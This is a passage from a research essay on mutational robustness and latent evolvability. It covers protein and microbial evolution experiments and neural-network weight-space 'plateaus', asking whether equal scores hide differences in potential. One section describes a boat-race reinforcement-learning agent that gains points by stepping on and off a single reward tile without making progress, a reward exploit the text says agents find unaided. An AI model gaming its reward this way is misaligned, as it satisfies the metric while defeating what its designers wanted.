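The P450 populations differed only in size. At the end, 50% of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the lines with one gene at a time, and proteins from the large population were also more stable. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* reports a figure of 48% for the starting gene, so most of the difference arose because the single-gene lines lost robustness while they continued to pass the same test. The starting gene was probably already robust because it came from an earlier large population.

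In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) evolved a yellow fluorescent protein in *E. coli* for four rounds under strong, weak or no selection for yellow fluorescence, with four populations in each group. They then selected all 12 populations for green fluorescence for four more rounds.

| Selection for yellow | Cells that survived each round | Yellow fluorescence after four rounds | Evolution of green |
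|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Brightest 20%, roughly | Up 92.5% | Fastest |
| Weak | All those brighter than background | Down in round one, then steady | Slower |
| None | No selection for brightness | Below 5% of the original | Slowest |

Weak selection left more genetic variety in the population but did not beat strong selection, so variety was not all that mattered. The two mutations responsible for the change to green were rarer under strong selection at the end of phase one, but they later spread faster in those populations. A protein that acquires one of them usually acquires other, mostly harmful mutations as well, and the strongly selected proteins tolerated these better.

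Before selection for green began, Zheng and colleagues also mutated each population and counted the variants that glowed greener than the original protein. These variants were 3.8 times as common after strong selection as after weak selection, and 326 times as common as after no selection. The populations later evolved green fluorescence in the same order.

The cause was how reliably the proteins folded. More of the strongly selected proteins regained their shape after the researchers unfolded them. Stability differed little at 37°C, the temperature of the experiment, where proteins from all the populations kept more than 95% of their fluorescence for 12 hours.

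In this experiment, ranking the groups by yellow fluorescence after phase one would have correctly predicted which would evolve green fastest. Yellow fluorescence almost doubled in the strongly selected populations, so they were not on a plateau. The weakly selected populations come closer to deceptive flatness. Their yellow fluorescence held steady for three rounds, but they had accumulated more harmful mutations, which later slowed the spread of the two mutations needed for green.

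In an earlier experiment, Wagner's laboratory had evolved the same protein from yellow to green, comparing populations with and without cryptic variation. The populations with it reached higher fitness in the new environment and evolved a greater variety of solutions, so they had more latent potential. Phase one was not strictly neutral there either, because some of the accumulated mutations were harmful, but they allowed useful mutations to appear in a different order. Together, the two experiments suggest that some variation is better than none, but more is not always better. The populations that evolved without any selection did worst, although nothing had limited their variation.

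*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which *E. coli* carrying either one or two copies of a fluorescent protein gene evolved under selection for a different colour. Populations with two copies accumulated more mutations, as one would expect if the spare copy is free to change. But they did not consistently evolve the new colour faster, because one copy often stopped working before it could acquire a new role.

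### What stability does not explain

Selection for stability does not account for all the results. In the P450 lines with one gene at a time, a more stable gene had no others to outcompete. Bloom and colleagues also divided each enzyme's activity by the amount of correctly folded enzyme, so producing more of it would not have raised the result. But they measured total product, and P450 enzymes eventually stop working permanently, so some of the general rise or fall in activity could come from changes in how long the enzymes lasted. The shifts in preference between families of substrate are harder to explain by such changes.

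The difference between NDM1 and VIM2 is even harder to explain by stability. The two enzymes were about equally stable at the start, and VIM2 was consistently more stable during the experiment, but NDM1 improved about a hundred times as much.

In *Environmental Change Exposes Beneficial Epistatic Interactions in a Catalytic RNA*, Hayden and Wagner (2012) report that the mutations they studied increased the RNA's activity but made its structure less stable.

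The stability objection is therefore right about part of the effect, particularly in large populations of proteins. It applies more to calling the process drift than to the argument about fitness, which holds whether chance or selection drives the change. Evaluators can also measure stability directly, since a protein's melting temperature, or the share of its molecules that refold, can reveal a difference that a test of its normal function misses.

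## Whether present fitness predicts later success in microbes

In the experiments on enzymes and RNA, researchers chose what to select for and often deliberately left room for neutral change. Bacteria and yeast in a flask are always under selection to grow faster, so their fitness tends to rise rather than stay level. This makes them less suitable for studying drift, but they can help answer the more practical question of how often present fitness is a poor guide to later success. If the fittest lineage today is nearly always the most successful one later, an evaluator who looks only at fitness will rarely pick the wrong lineage. Nobody has measured an overall error rate, but one long experiment with bacteria has produced two well-studied cases in which fitness failed to predict later success, and a large competition among yeast strains shows how accurate such predictions can be.

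### Lenski's long-term experiment

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Each population lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of the culture to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold (about 6.6 generations) before the glucose runs out. Lenski reports in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that the populations have reached 75,000 generations.

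Every 500 generations, the researchers also freeze a sample of each population. They can revive these bacteria years later and make them compete with their descendants. They can also restart evolution from a frozen sample to see whether the same thing happens again. Biologists call this a replay.

### Winners that started out behind

By generation 500, one of the populations already contained several genetically distinct groups. By generation 1,500, the descendants of one group had taken over and the others had died out. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (*Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, 2011) revived two bacteria from the eventual winning group and two from the losing groups, and grew each into a pure strain, or clone. All four clones were 13% to 23% fitter than the ancestor, but the two winners were on average 6.3% less fit than the two losers.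 If that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 generations.

The winners might simply have been lucky and gained a very good mutation just in time. To check this, the researchers started ten new populations from each of the four clones and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had originally coexisted. The first beneficial mutations to spread raised fitness by 1.8 percentage points more in the winners' populations, which still left them about 4.5% behind. By the end, however, they were on average 2.1% ahead, though not every descendant of a winner beat every descendant of a loser.

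Woods and colleagues sequenced eight evolved clones, four from each side. The winners' descendants had gained 16 mutations and the losers' 15, so the winners did not mutate faster. But some of those mutations had different effects on the two sides. Biologists call this epistasis, meaning that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are already present.

The main example involves two genes, *topA*, which affects how tightly the DNA is coiled, and *spoT*, which helps to regulate many other genes. Both groups had a mutation in *topA*, and the two mutations changed neighbouring amino acids in the protein. A certain *spoT* mutation raises the ancestor's fitness by about 9%. It is just as useful with the winners' version of *topA*, but has little or no benefit with the losers' version. In the replays, *spoT* mutations spread in 6 of the winners' 20 populations and in none of the losers'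 20. The losers' early mutations had together raised their fitness more than the winners' had, but their version of *topA* removed most or all of the benefit of one of the best later mutations.

This interaction can't be the whole explanation, because 14 of the winners' populations improved without a *spoT* mutation. The replays were also easier for the winners than the original experiment, because each population had its own flask and could not be driven to extinction by a fitter rival. In the original population, the winners had to catch up before they died out, so they probably needed some luck as well as greater potential.

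In The Scientist's *Evolvability, observed*, the population geneticist Michael Desai, who was not involved in the study, called it one of the first systematic demonstrations of selection for evolvability. An evaluator who kept the fittest clones at generation 500 would have discarded the lineage that eventually won. Unlike in a plateau, the clones did differ in fitness, and measuring that difference more precisely would only have increased the evaluator's confidence in the wrong ones.

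### A second food in the flask

The medium in Lenski's experiment contains about 12 times as much citrate as glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't make the protein that carries citrate into the cell. After about 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved a weak ability to use citrate in these conditions. By about generation 33,000, that population had become much better at it and had grown several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability after 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020).

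Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported the discovery in 2008, along with a large set of replays. They wanted to know whether the ability depended only on a very rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve. If it depended only on a rare mutation, clones from every period should have been equally likely to evolve it again. According to the summary in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012), 13 of 270 clones from different points in the population's history produced citrate users, all from generation 20,000 or later. Separate tests confirmed that these later clones produced citrate-using mutants at a higher rate than the others, although still very rarely.

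Blount and colleagues then sequenced the genomes of 29 clones and drew up a family tree. Three branches had coexisted since at least generation 20,000. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones from the branch that later evolved citrate use had produced citrate users, compared with 4 of the 152 from the other two branches. The researchers concluded that at least two enabling mutations had occurred, one before the three branches separated and another in the successful branch.

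They also found the mutation that switched the ability on. The *E. coli* gene *citT* encodes a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when oxygen is present. The mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed the two copies side by side, which put one copy of *citT* behind a promoter (DNA that turns on a gene) that works in oxygen. The researchers then put many copies of this new arrangement into the ancestor and one clone from each of the three branches. All four could grow on citrate, but only the clone from the successful branch grew well. The others grew slowly and erratically.

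This is good evidence that the clones differed in latent potential. None of them could grow on citrate before the change, but the same change gave one of them a much more useful ability than it gave the others. The researchers knew of no visible trait that marked a clone with an enabling mutation, so they could identify one only by letting clones evolve or by altering their genes.

Even the arrival of the ability to use citrate would have been hard to detect in the population's average fitness. In the earliest known citrate user, the mutation gave an advantage of about 2%. When such bacteria make up 1% of a population, they raise its average fitness by 0.02%. The smallest difference these competition experiments can reliably detect is about 1%.

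### Were the enabling mutations neutral?

Later work suggests that at least some of the mutations that enabled citrate use were beneficial rather than neutral, so citrate use is probably a weaker example of drift making a new ability possible.

*E. coli* releases acetate as waste when it feeds on glucose, and can consume the acetate later. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, found that before citrate use evolved, the ancestors of the citrate users had acquired a mutation in *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme that helps to process acetate. The mutation was immediately useful because it improved growth on acetate, and it later helped the first weak citrate users to survive.

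Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, then tested what would have happened if the *citT* mutation had occurred earlier. They inserted a single copy of the switched-on gene into the ancestor and into clones from different points in the population's history, and measured how each modified strain competed with an otherwise identical strain without it. Inserting one copy reproduces the original mutation more closely than adding many. The table shows the results for the lineage that led to citrate use.

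| When the clones lived | Effect on fitness of switching on *citT* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The mutation was probably already slightly beneficial in the ancestor. It would still have been unlikely to succeed, because many other mutations early in the experiment gave a larger advantage by improving growth on glucose, and bacteria with those mutations would have displaced the first citrate users. The mutation later became harmful in this lineage. By the time it was beneficial again, the population was improving so slowly on glucose that the mutation's 2.4% advantage was larger than that of a typical successful mutation. The first citrate users could therefore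 survive long enough to acquire the further mutations that made citrate use efficient.

The population's fitness kept rising throughout, although more and more slowly. An evaluator tracking fitness would have seen steady progress while the lineage's potential to use citrate fell and then recovered. Most of the mutations that Leon and colleagues suspect of causing these changes were beneficial. The loss of potential coincided with a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that has mutated in all 12 populations and whose deletion makes the ancestor fitter. The recovery coincided with the *gltA* mutation and another that improves growth on acetate. The evidence is strongest for *gltA*, because removing its mutation from the earliest known citrate user makes the switched-on *citT* very harmful.

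The last change in the table, from roughly neutral to beneficial, remains unexplained. Leon and colleagues point to a mutation near some genes for making amino acids but have not tested its effect, so it could have been neutral. Overall, the citrate case is strong evidence that changes in potential can go undetected in fitness measurements, but weak evidence that drift caused those changes.

### Citrate use in weeks instead of years

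Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's procedure. They grew several strains of *E. coli* either on citrate alone or on citrate plus enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations. In the latter experiments, they moved the bacteria to a fresh flask once a week rather than once a day, so the bacteria spent days with only citrate to eat after the other food ran out.

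The researchers obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. Weak citrate use appeared in as few as 12 generations and efficient use within 100. Where they sequenced the genomes, they found the same kinds of change as in Lenski's population, including new promoters for *citT*. Even the ancestor of Lenski's populations evolved weak citrate use, in 63 days, in a medium with the same concentrations of glucose and citrate as the original. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the 33,000 generations reflected "merely experimental conditions". (They also objected to describing the citrate users as a new species, which is a separate dispute.)

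Leon and colleagues reply that this kind of selection hides the differences they were studying. If the alternative is starvation, any ability to use citrate is an advantage, whatever other mutations a bacterium has. In Lenski's flasks, the bacteria are without glucose for only about 16 to 18 hours a day, and then compete for fresh glucose. A mutant that is slow to resume growing loses that competition even if it can reach a higher density when grown alone. Leon and colleagues found this delay in the clones that the *citT* mutation harmed most.

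I think the reply succeeds, but accepting it means that a claim about latent potential has to specify the conditions under which the system will change, as well as the system. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the ancestor did not need thousands of generations of preparation to become able to use citrate. They did not test clones from later in Lenski's experiment, so their results do not show that all the clones had the same potential in his flasks. The replays and Leon and colleagues' measurements are direct evidence that the clones' potential differed there.

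The quick result is partly encouraging for evaluators. Changing the conditions of selection showed that the ancestor was two months away from growing on citrate, which measuring its growth on glucose would never have revealed. But an evaluator would have had to think of trying citrate, and the failure to evolve the ability under the original conditions would have been misleading for 15 years.

### Three hundred yeasts

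Both of these cases are memorable partly because fitness failed to predict later success, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often it fails. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides a better basis. The researchers mixed more than 300 strains of baker's yeast from a wide range of places and habitats, and let them compete in six media, with 20 flasks for each medium. Every strain carried its own DNA tag, so the researchers could follow its share of the population by sequencing.

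In two of the media, a single strain took over all 20 flasks within five transfers to fresh medium, and the researchers stopped those experiments after 184 generations. They continued the experiments in the other four media for up to about 720 generations. They called a strain a finalist if it made up at least 1% of the yeast in at least one flask at the end. No medium had more than five finalists, and every finalist had been in the top 5% for initial fitness in that medium. If initial fitness had made no difference, the chance of three finalists all coming from the top 5% would have been about 1 in 8,000.

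This is impressive, but the test somewhat favoured initial fitness as a predictor. Khristich and colleagues estimated it from the first few transfers of the same competition, when most strains were already disappearing. A strain that shrinks quickly for five transfers has few cells left and is therefore less likely to win later. Finalists also tended to start with a larger share of the population, which gave them more cells that could acquire a useful mutation. The researchers note that strains with low initial fitness died out so early that they had almost no chance to show any greater ability to adapt.

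Fitness predicted success less reliably among the fittest strains. The top 5% contained about 15 strains, most of which never became finalists. In one medium, the leading strains changed in much the same way in every flask for about 30 transfers, or 200 to 300 generations, and then the flasks began to differ. One strain had fallen below one cell in a thousand when it suddenly increased, apparently because of a new mutation. Most of the evolved finalists tested were fitter than their ancestors, so adaptation during the competition probably affected which strains won.

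Adapting to one medium could also reduce fitness in another. One strain was among the fittest both in this medium and in a related one. After it evolved in this medium, most of its descendants were less fit in the related one than the original strain.

### The less fit often improve more

Lower fitness can also predict greater evolvability, meaning a larger increase in fitness when a strain evolves. In *Escherichia coli rpoB mutants have increased evolvability in proportion to their fitness defects* (2010), Barrick, Kauth, Strelioff and Lenski studied *E. coli* with different mutations in *rpoB*, a gene for part of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Mutants with larger fitness defects gained more fitness when they evolved.

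*The cost of antibiotic resistance depends on evolutionary history in Escherichia coli* reports on three mutants that resist the antibiotic rifampicin. Without the antibiotic, two were less fit than the normal strain and one was fitter. After about 200 generations without it, the two weaker mutants had gained the most fitness, and the resistant and normal strains were similarly fit on average. With so few strains, the experiment may have missed some remaining differences.

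Biologists have found this pattern in several microbes and call it the rule of declining adaptability. Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*, found a version of it in *E. coli* that were already resistant to one antibiotic and had to adapt to related ones. The fitter strains had beneficial mutations more often, but the benefits were smaller. Some strains did not follow the rule.

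A less fit strain can improve more than a fitter one and still stay behind. Suppose two strains have fitness 0.9 and 1.0, and each closes half of its remaining distance to 1.2 every 100 generations. After 100 generations they are at 1.05 and 1.10, and after 200 at 1.125 and 1.15. The weaker strain gains more in both periods but never catches up. If every strain followed this rule exactly, present fitness would perfectly predict how the strains rank later, even though the least fit strain was the most evolvable.

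The rule can therefore help explain why the eventual winners in Woods and colleagues' study, which were less fit at the start, caught up, but not why they took the lead. It would at most close the initial gap of 6.3%, whereas the winners went on to gain a lead of 2.1%. Explaining that lead requires something specific about the two groups, such as the interaction between *topA* and *spoT*. The rule is also about overall gains in fitness, and does not predict whether a strain can evolve a particular new ability such as citrate use.

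### How big the gap is

The yeast and bacterial results are compatible because a difference in evolvability can only matter if the less fit lineage survives long enough to benefit from it. Suppose one yeast strain leaves 10% fewer offspring per generation than another. After 80 generations, or about ten transfers, its numbers relative to the other strain will have fallen by a factor of about 4,600. If it leaves only 1% fewer, its relative numbers will still be 45% of what they were at the start, and a single beneficial mutation could put it ahead.

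Many of the 300 yeast strains were so far behind in fitness that they had effectively lost before new mutations had much effect. The *E. coli* clones in Woods and colleagues' experiment shared an ancestor only 500 generations earlier, and a fitness gap of 6.3% was smaller than the benefit of the best mutations still available, such as the 9% from *spoT*. There was also more time for the fitness ranking of the *E. coli* clones to change. In the replays, the eventual winners were still behind after their first beneficial mutation and overtook the losers only after several.

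Fitness is thus most useful for predicting the near future of lineages whose fitness differs a lot, in the environment where it was measured. When two lineages are equally fit, as on a plateau, even a small difference in evolvability can affect which one does better later, because there is no fitness gap to overcome. The yeast competition, where fitness predicted success, therefore gives little reassurance about systems whose scores are level.

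Telling a small difference in potential from luck also takes many replicates. Suppose two equally fit strains compete, and the more evolvable one wins 60% of the time. A researcher would need about 194 replicate flasks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even contest. Khristich and colleagues had at most 20 for each medium, and they recommend that future experiments use fewer strains and many more replicates.

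## Whether trained neural networks have neutral networks of their own

Artificial neural networks are easier to compare than yeast or bacteria because researchers can read every weight, make exact copies, and test two networks on identical inputs. Once researchers define machine learning equivalents for the biological terms, they can check directly whether networks with the same score differ internally.

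### From genotypes to weights

| Evolution | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Genotype | The network's weights |
| Phenotype | Its behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input |
| Fitness | Its training loss or benchmark score |
| Mutation | A small change to the weights |
| Neutral network | A connected region of weights with the same behaviour or the same score |

The comparison is loose in places. Weights can change by any amount, so a network has no fixed number of neighbours, and "the same" has to mean "the same within some tolerance". Mutation is also blind, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient at each step to move the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. On a perfectly level plateau the gradient is zero, so this rule alone would not make the weights drift across it, however large it is.

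Plateaus are certain to exist when a test is small compared with the number of weights. For example, an image classifier with 22 million weights that produces 1,000 numbers for each of 512 test images has 512,000 outputs in total. For very small changes to the weights, keeping all these outputs fixed rules out at most 512,000 independent directions. More than 21 million directions remain, though moving along them may not change anything important.

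### Differences that change nothing

Some differences between networks are trivial. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10^89 equivalent orderings.

Rescaling a neuron's weights is almost as trivial. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose such a neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. An input of 5 becomes 10 inside the neuron and adds 30 to the output. If the weights are 20 and 0.3 instead, the same input becomes 100 inside the neuron but still adds 30 to the output.

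However, the two versions respond differently to further changes. Adding 1 to the outgoing weight raises the neuron's contribution to 40 in the original version and to 130 in the rescaled one. Rescaling can therefore change the effect of a mutation of a given size, even though it never changes the network's current behaviour. Swapping neurons doesn't change the effect of mutations. Researchers looking for real internal differences usually try to exclude both rescaling and swapping.

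### Paths between trained networks

Training the same network twice from different random starting weights gives two very different sets of weights. In 2018, researchers discovered that simple curved paths connect such solutions, with training loss staying close to zero along the way. This is called mode connectivity. Researchers had previously assumed that the solutions were isolated, with high loss everywhere between them. Gavrilets made a similar point about fitness landscapes with many dimensions, where valleys may not be an obstacle.

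Wilson (2025) stresses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the networks along such a path make different predictions on new examples. Swapping and rescaling neurons could not produce those differences. In biological terms, fitness stays constant along the path while phenotype changes.

These paths show that plateaus can be very long. But researchers found the paths by searching for a route between two trained networks, which reveals little about how much variety surrounds a single network.

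### Walking along a plateau

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, developed a way to explore from one trained network, which they call the anchor. It works as follows:

1. Record the anchor's outputs on a fixed sample of inputs, the probe set. For any other weights, the mismatch is half the average squared difference from those outputs. It is zero at the anchor.
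2. Find the flat directions. Since the mismatch is at its minimum, a small change δ in the weights raises it by about ½δᵀHδ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the mismatch curves in each direction. Directions with almost no curvature count as flat.
3. Take a small step in a flat direction.
4. Restore the outputs with a few steps of ordinary training on the mismatch.
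5. Recompute the flat directions from time to time, because they turn as the weights change, and repeat.

A network with only two weights shows why the last two steps are necessary. Suppose the output is a × b × input, with a and b both equal to 1. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes their product to 1.21, but raising a and lowering b by 0.1 changes it only to 0.99, so the flat direction is to move them by equal amounts in opposite directions. Correcting the weights to 1.105 and 0.905 restores the product to 1. To keep it there, a now has to rise by about 1.22 for every 1 that b falls, so the old flat direction is slightly wrong.

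This toy walk only rescales the weights, so it finds nothing new. A walk on a real network is interesting only if it does more than rescale the weights.

An undirected walk picks flat directions at random, which is roughly like genetic drift. A steered walk picks the flat directions that most increase some chosen quantity, such as how far the network's internal activity differs from the anchor's. This is more like selective breeding for one trait while holding another constant. Many of the most striking results come from steered walks, so they show what is possible at a given level of performance rather than what is typical.

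### A memory without resting states

Huang and colleagues first used small recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. Each network had three inputs and had to keep reporting the most recent nonzero value, +1 or −1, from each input. After normal training, the networks had eight stable resting states, one for each combination of three values, arranged like the corners of a cube.

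An undirected walk removed all eight resting states, but accuracy was still above 99.9%. The internal state now kept moving even without input, though it stayed within one of eight separate regions. Most of the movement was in directions that did not affect the output.

The altered networks behaved differently outside normal conditions. When the researchers disturbed the networks' internal states, one they had steered toward a different pattern of activity recovered less well than the anchor. Another, steered toward different dynamics, gradually lost its memory during long periods without input. Unusually strong inputs disrupted the network from the undirected walk but not the others. Swapping or rescaling neurons cannot explain these differences, because it leaves the output the same for every input. The networks therefore differed in latent capability, although they did equally well on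 the original task.

### Large internal changes in an image classifier

In a larger test, Huang and colleagues used a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. They changed the model to make its internal activity as different as possible from the original while keeping its outputs nearly fixed on 512 photographs from another collection.

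They measured this with CKA, which compares which inputs two networks represent as similar. A score of 1 means the pattern is the same, and the order of the neurons does not affect the score. The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, a measure of their overall size, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%. Yet seven other trained models, and even an untrained network with random weights, had representations more similar to the original's than the altered network did.

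General damage does not explain this, because random weight changes that lowered accuracy as much left the CKA score above 0.98. The steered networks also tended to succeed and fail on the same new images as the original. They agreed with it about as closely as networks made by repeating its final stage of training with a different random seed.

The comparison with an untrained network is still easy to overinterpret, because the walk deliberately minimised the score used in the comparison and nobody had done that for the other models. When the researchers steered the walk by a different measure, based on which images are nearest to each other, the network became less similar to the original than every other trained model was, but stayed more similar than an untrained one. Both measures also include any activity that later layers ignore, so a low score doesn't prove that the network classifies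 images by a new method.

### Fixing the score instead of the outputs

The walks described so far kept the outputs almost constant, so they explored a plateau of behaviour. A plateau of fitness is larger because different outputs can have the same loss. Huang and colleagues compared the two by repeating the image-classifier walk on 512 labelled images with three quantities held fixed. The table shows how many of the original top predictions remained once CKA similarity had fallen by 0.6.

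| What the walk kept fixed | Numbers to match | Unchanged predictions on the 512 images |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs for each image | 512,000 | 99.3% |
| The loss on each image | 512 | 87.5% |
| The average loss | 1 | 79.3% |

When only the average loss was held fixed, about one prediction in five changed, much like the flipped answers in compressed language models. Accuracy on new images fell considerably more when the walk preserved a loss than when it preserved the outputs. A developer who tracked only the average loss on those 512 images would have missed a decline that an ordinary accuracy test could detect.

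The boat race is an even clearer example of behaviour changing while a score stays level. In this reinforcement learning task, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards as it moves around a small square track. It gains 3 points whenever it enters one of four arrow tiles in the clockwise direction, and loses 1 point per move. The designers want the agent to make progress around the track, and they measure that progress with a separate score.

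In one lap, the agent makes eight moves and enters all four arrow tiles, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. It also earns 4 points by stepping on and off a single arrow tile for eight moves, without completing a lap.

Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on the separate progress score, all of which learned to circle the track. The researchers then steered them toward different behaviour while preserving only the points. Three of the ten began stepping on and off one tile, making no net progress. Agents trained on the points alone find this exploit without being steered.

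A level score can hide improvements too. In another experiment, a simulated fly had to find the source of an odour carried by the wind. Steering its behaviour while preserving its reward produced a fly that followed the edge of the odour plume instead of heading into it. When the wind changed direction partway through, the new fly reached the source more than twice as often as the original. It also sometimes succeeded when the odour was sparse, which the original never did.

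### The same skull from two different networks

All these walks matched outputs or rewards on a limited sample, so the networks could behave differently on other inputs. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, reduced this problem by studying networks whose entire behaviour can be shown in one image. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the image.

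One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from 15 variants. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that drew the images, and one lineage produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a second network with an equivalent layout, started it from random weights, and trained it in the ordinary way to draw the same skull, and the two images look identical.

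The networks build the image differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only in the final layer, after 12 layers of disorganised patterns. The researchers call this a "fractured entangled representation" because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces (fractured), and parts that should be independent affect one another (entangled).

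The researchers varied one weight at a time in each network. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing single weights distorted the image in meaningless ways. The two networks have the same phenotype but differ in latent potential, at least if the goal is to produce other skulls.

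The researchers chose the paper's examples to show each network at its best while still being representative, and they published the complete set. Whether a change is "meaningful" is also a matter of human judgement, and the researchers analysed only a few images.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using training instead of evolution. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target, and probably favoured images that kept producing interesting variants. The useful neighbours of Picbreeder's skull network may come from this history of selection, like those of the digital organisms in Kumawat and colleagues' changing environments. Kumar and colleagues avoid blaming the training algorithm, and suspect that aiming at a single fixed objective matters more. They also did not look for a level path between the two skull networks, so the pair is not an example of drift.

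Their evidence that large language models have the same problem is much weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. This shows that its arithmetic depended on the objects, but it doesn't show how the model stored arithmetic. A better test of addition could also find this difference, because it is a difference in behaviour.

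### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can sometimes work out exactly what method a network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their version had 59 numbers instead of 12. They found two main methods, and in both the network places the numbers around a circle.

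The method called the Clock adds the two numbers' angles on a clock face. For 10 and 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same position as 30 degrees, where the 1 is. To do this, the network has to multiply signals from the two inputs.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore get the sum from the line, without multiplying.

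The Pizza method fails for opposite numbers, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. A Pizza network and a Clock network could both do the task when intact, but removing circles revealed a difference. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4%, while the Clock network got 100%.

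McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods are versions of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons in the network narrows the answer to certain numbers, and several groups together identify the right one. The researchers found this pattern in both kinds of network and in networks with more layers.

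So the Clock and the Pizza are different methods when described in detail, but the same method when described more coarsely. The details can still matter for latent potential, as they did for the two sorting programs, because mutations and training steps act on them.

### Do networks become more alike as they grow?

The opposing view is that networks can differ less from one another as they become more powerful. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge toward a shared representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

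*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reexamined evidence from Huh and colleagues, who had given 1,024 pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, Huh's team listed the ten most similar items according to each model and counted how many were on both lists. Stronger language models' lists overlapped more with the vision models' lists.

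The agreement was still low. Koepke and colleagues measured an overlap of 13.5% for one pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million items to draw neighbours from, the overlap fell to 0.8%. That is far above chance but suggests that the models agree on broad categories and not on details. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable in the larger collections. The gains in agreement from stronger language models also levelled off among recent ones.

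Some similarity scores also rise with the size of the networks, even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain that wide layers produce more similarity by chance, and that deep networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched captions, and counted only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

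In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that some overall structure converges as well. They linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of connections and counted the connections that two models shared. After the same kind of correction, more capable models still shared more connections. Agreement was much weaker when the researchers also required the distances to match.

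These replies still leave a narrower but substantial form of convergence, in which models increasingly agree about which things are related. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) also argue in *Contravariance Theory* that some convergence is unavoidable. They prove that if one network's activity is a linear transformation of another's at two neighbouring layers, every neuron used for the task in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network, though the neurons' order and scale may differ. They also show that when networks have no spare neurons and the task is hard enough, a linear match at the last layer implies linear matches at the earlier ones.

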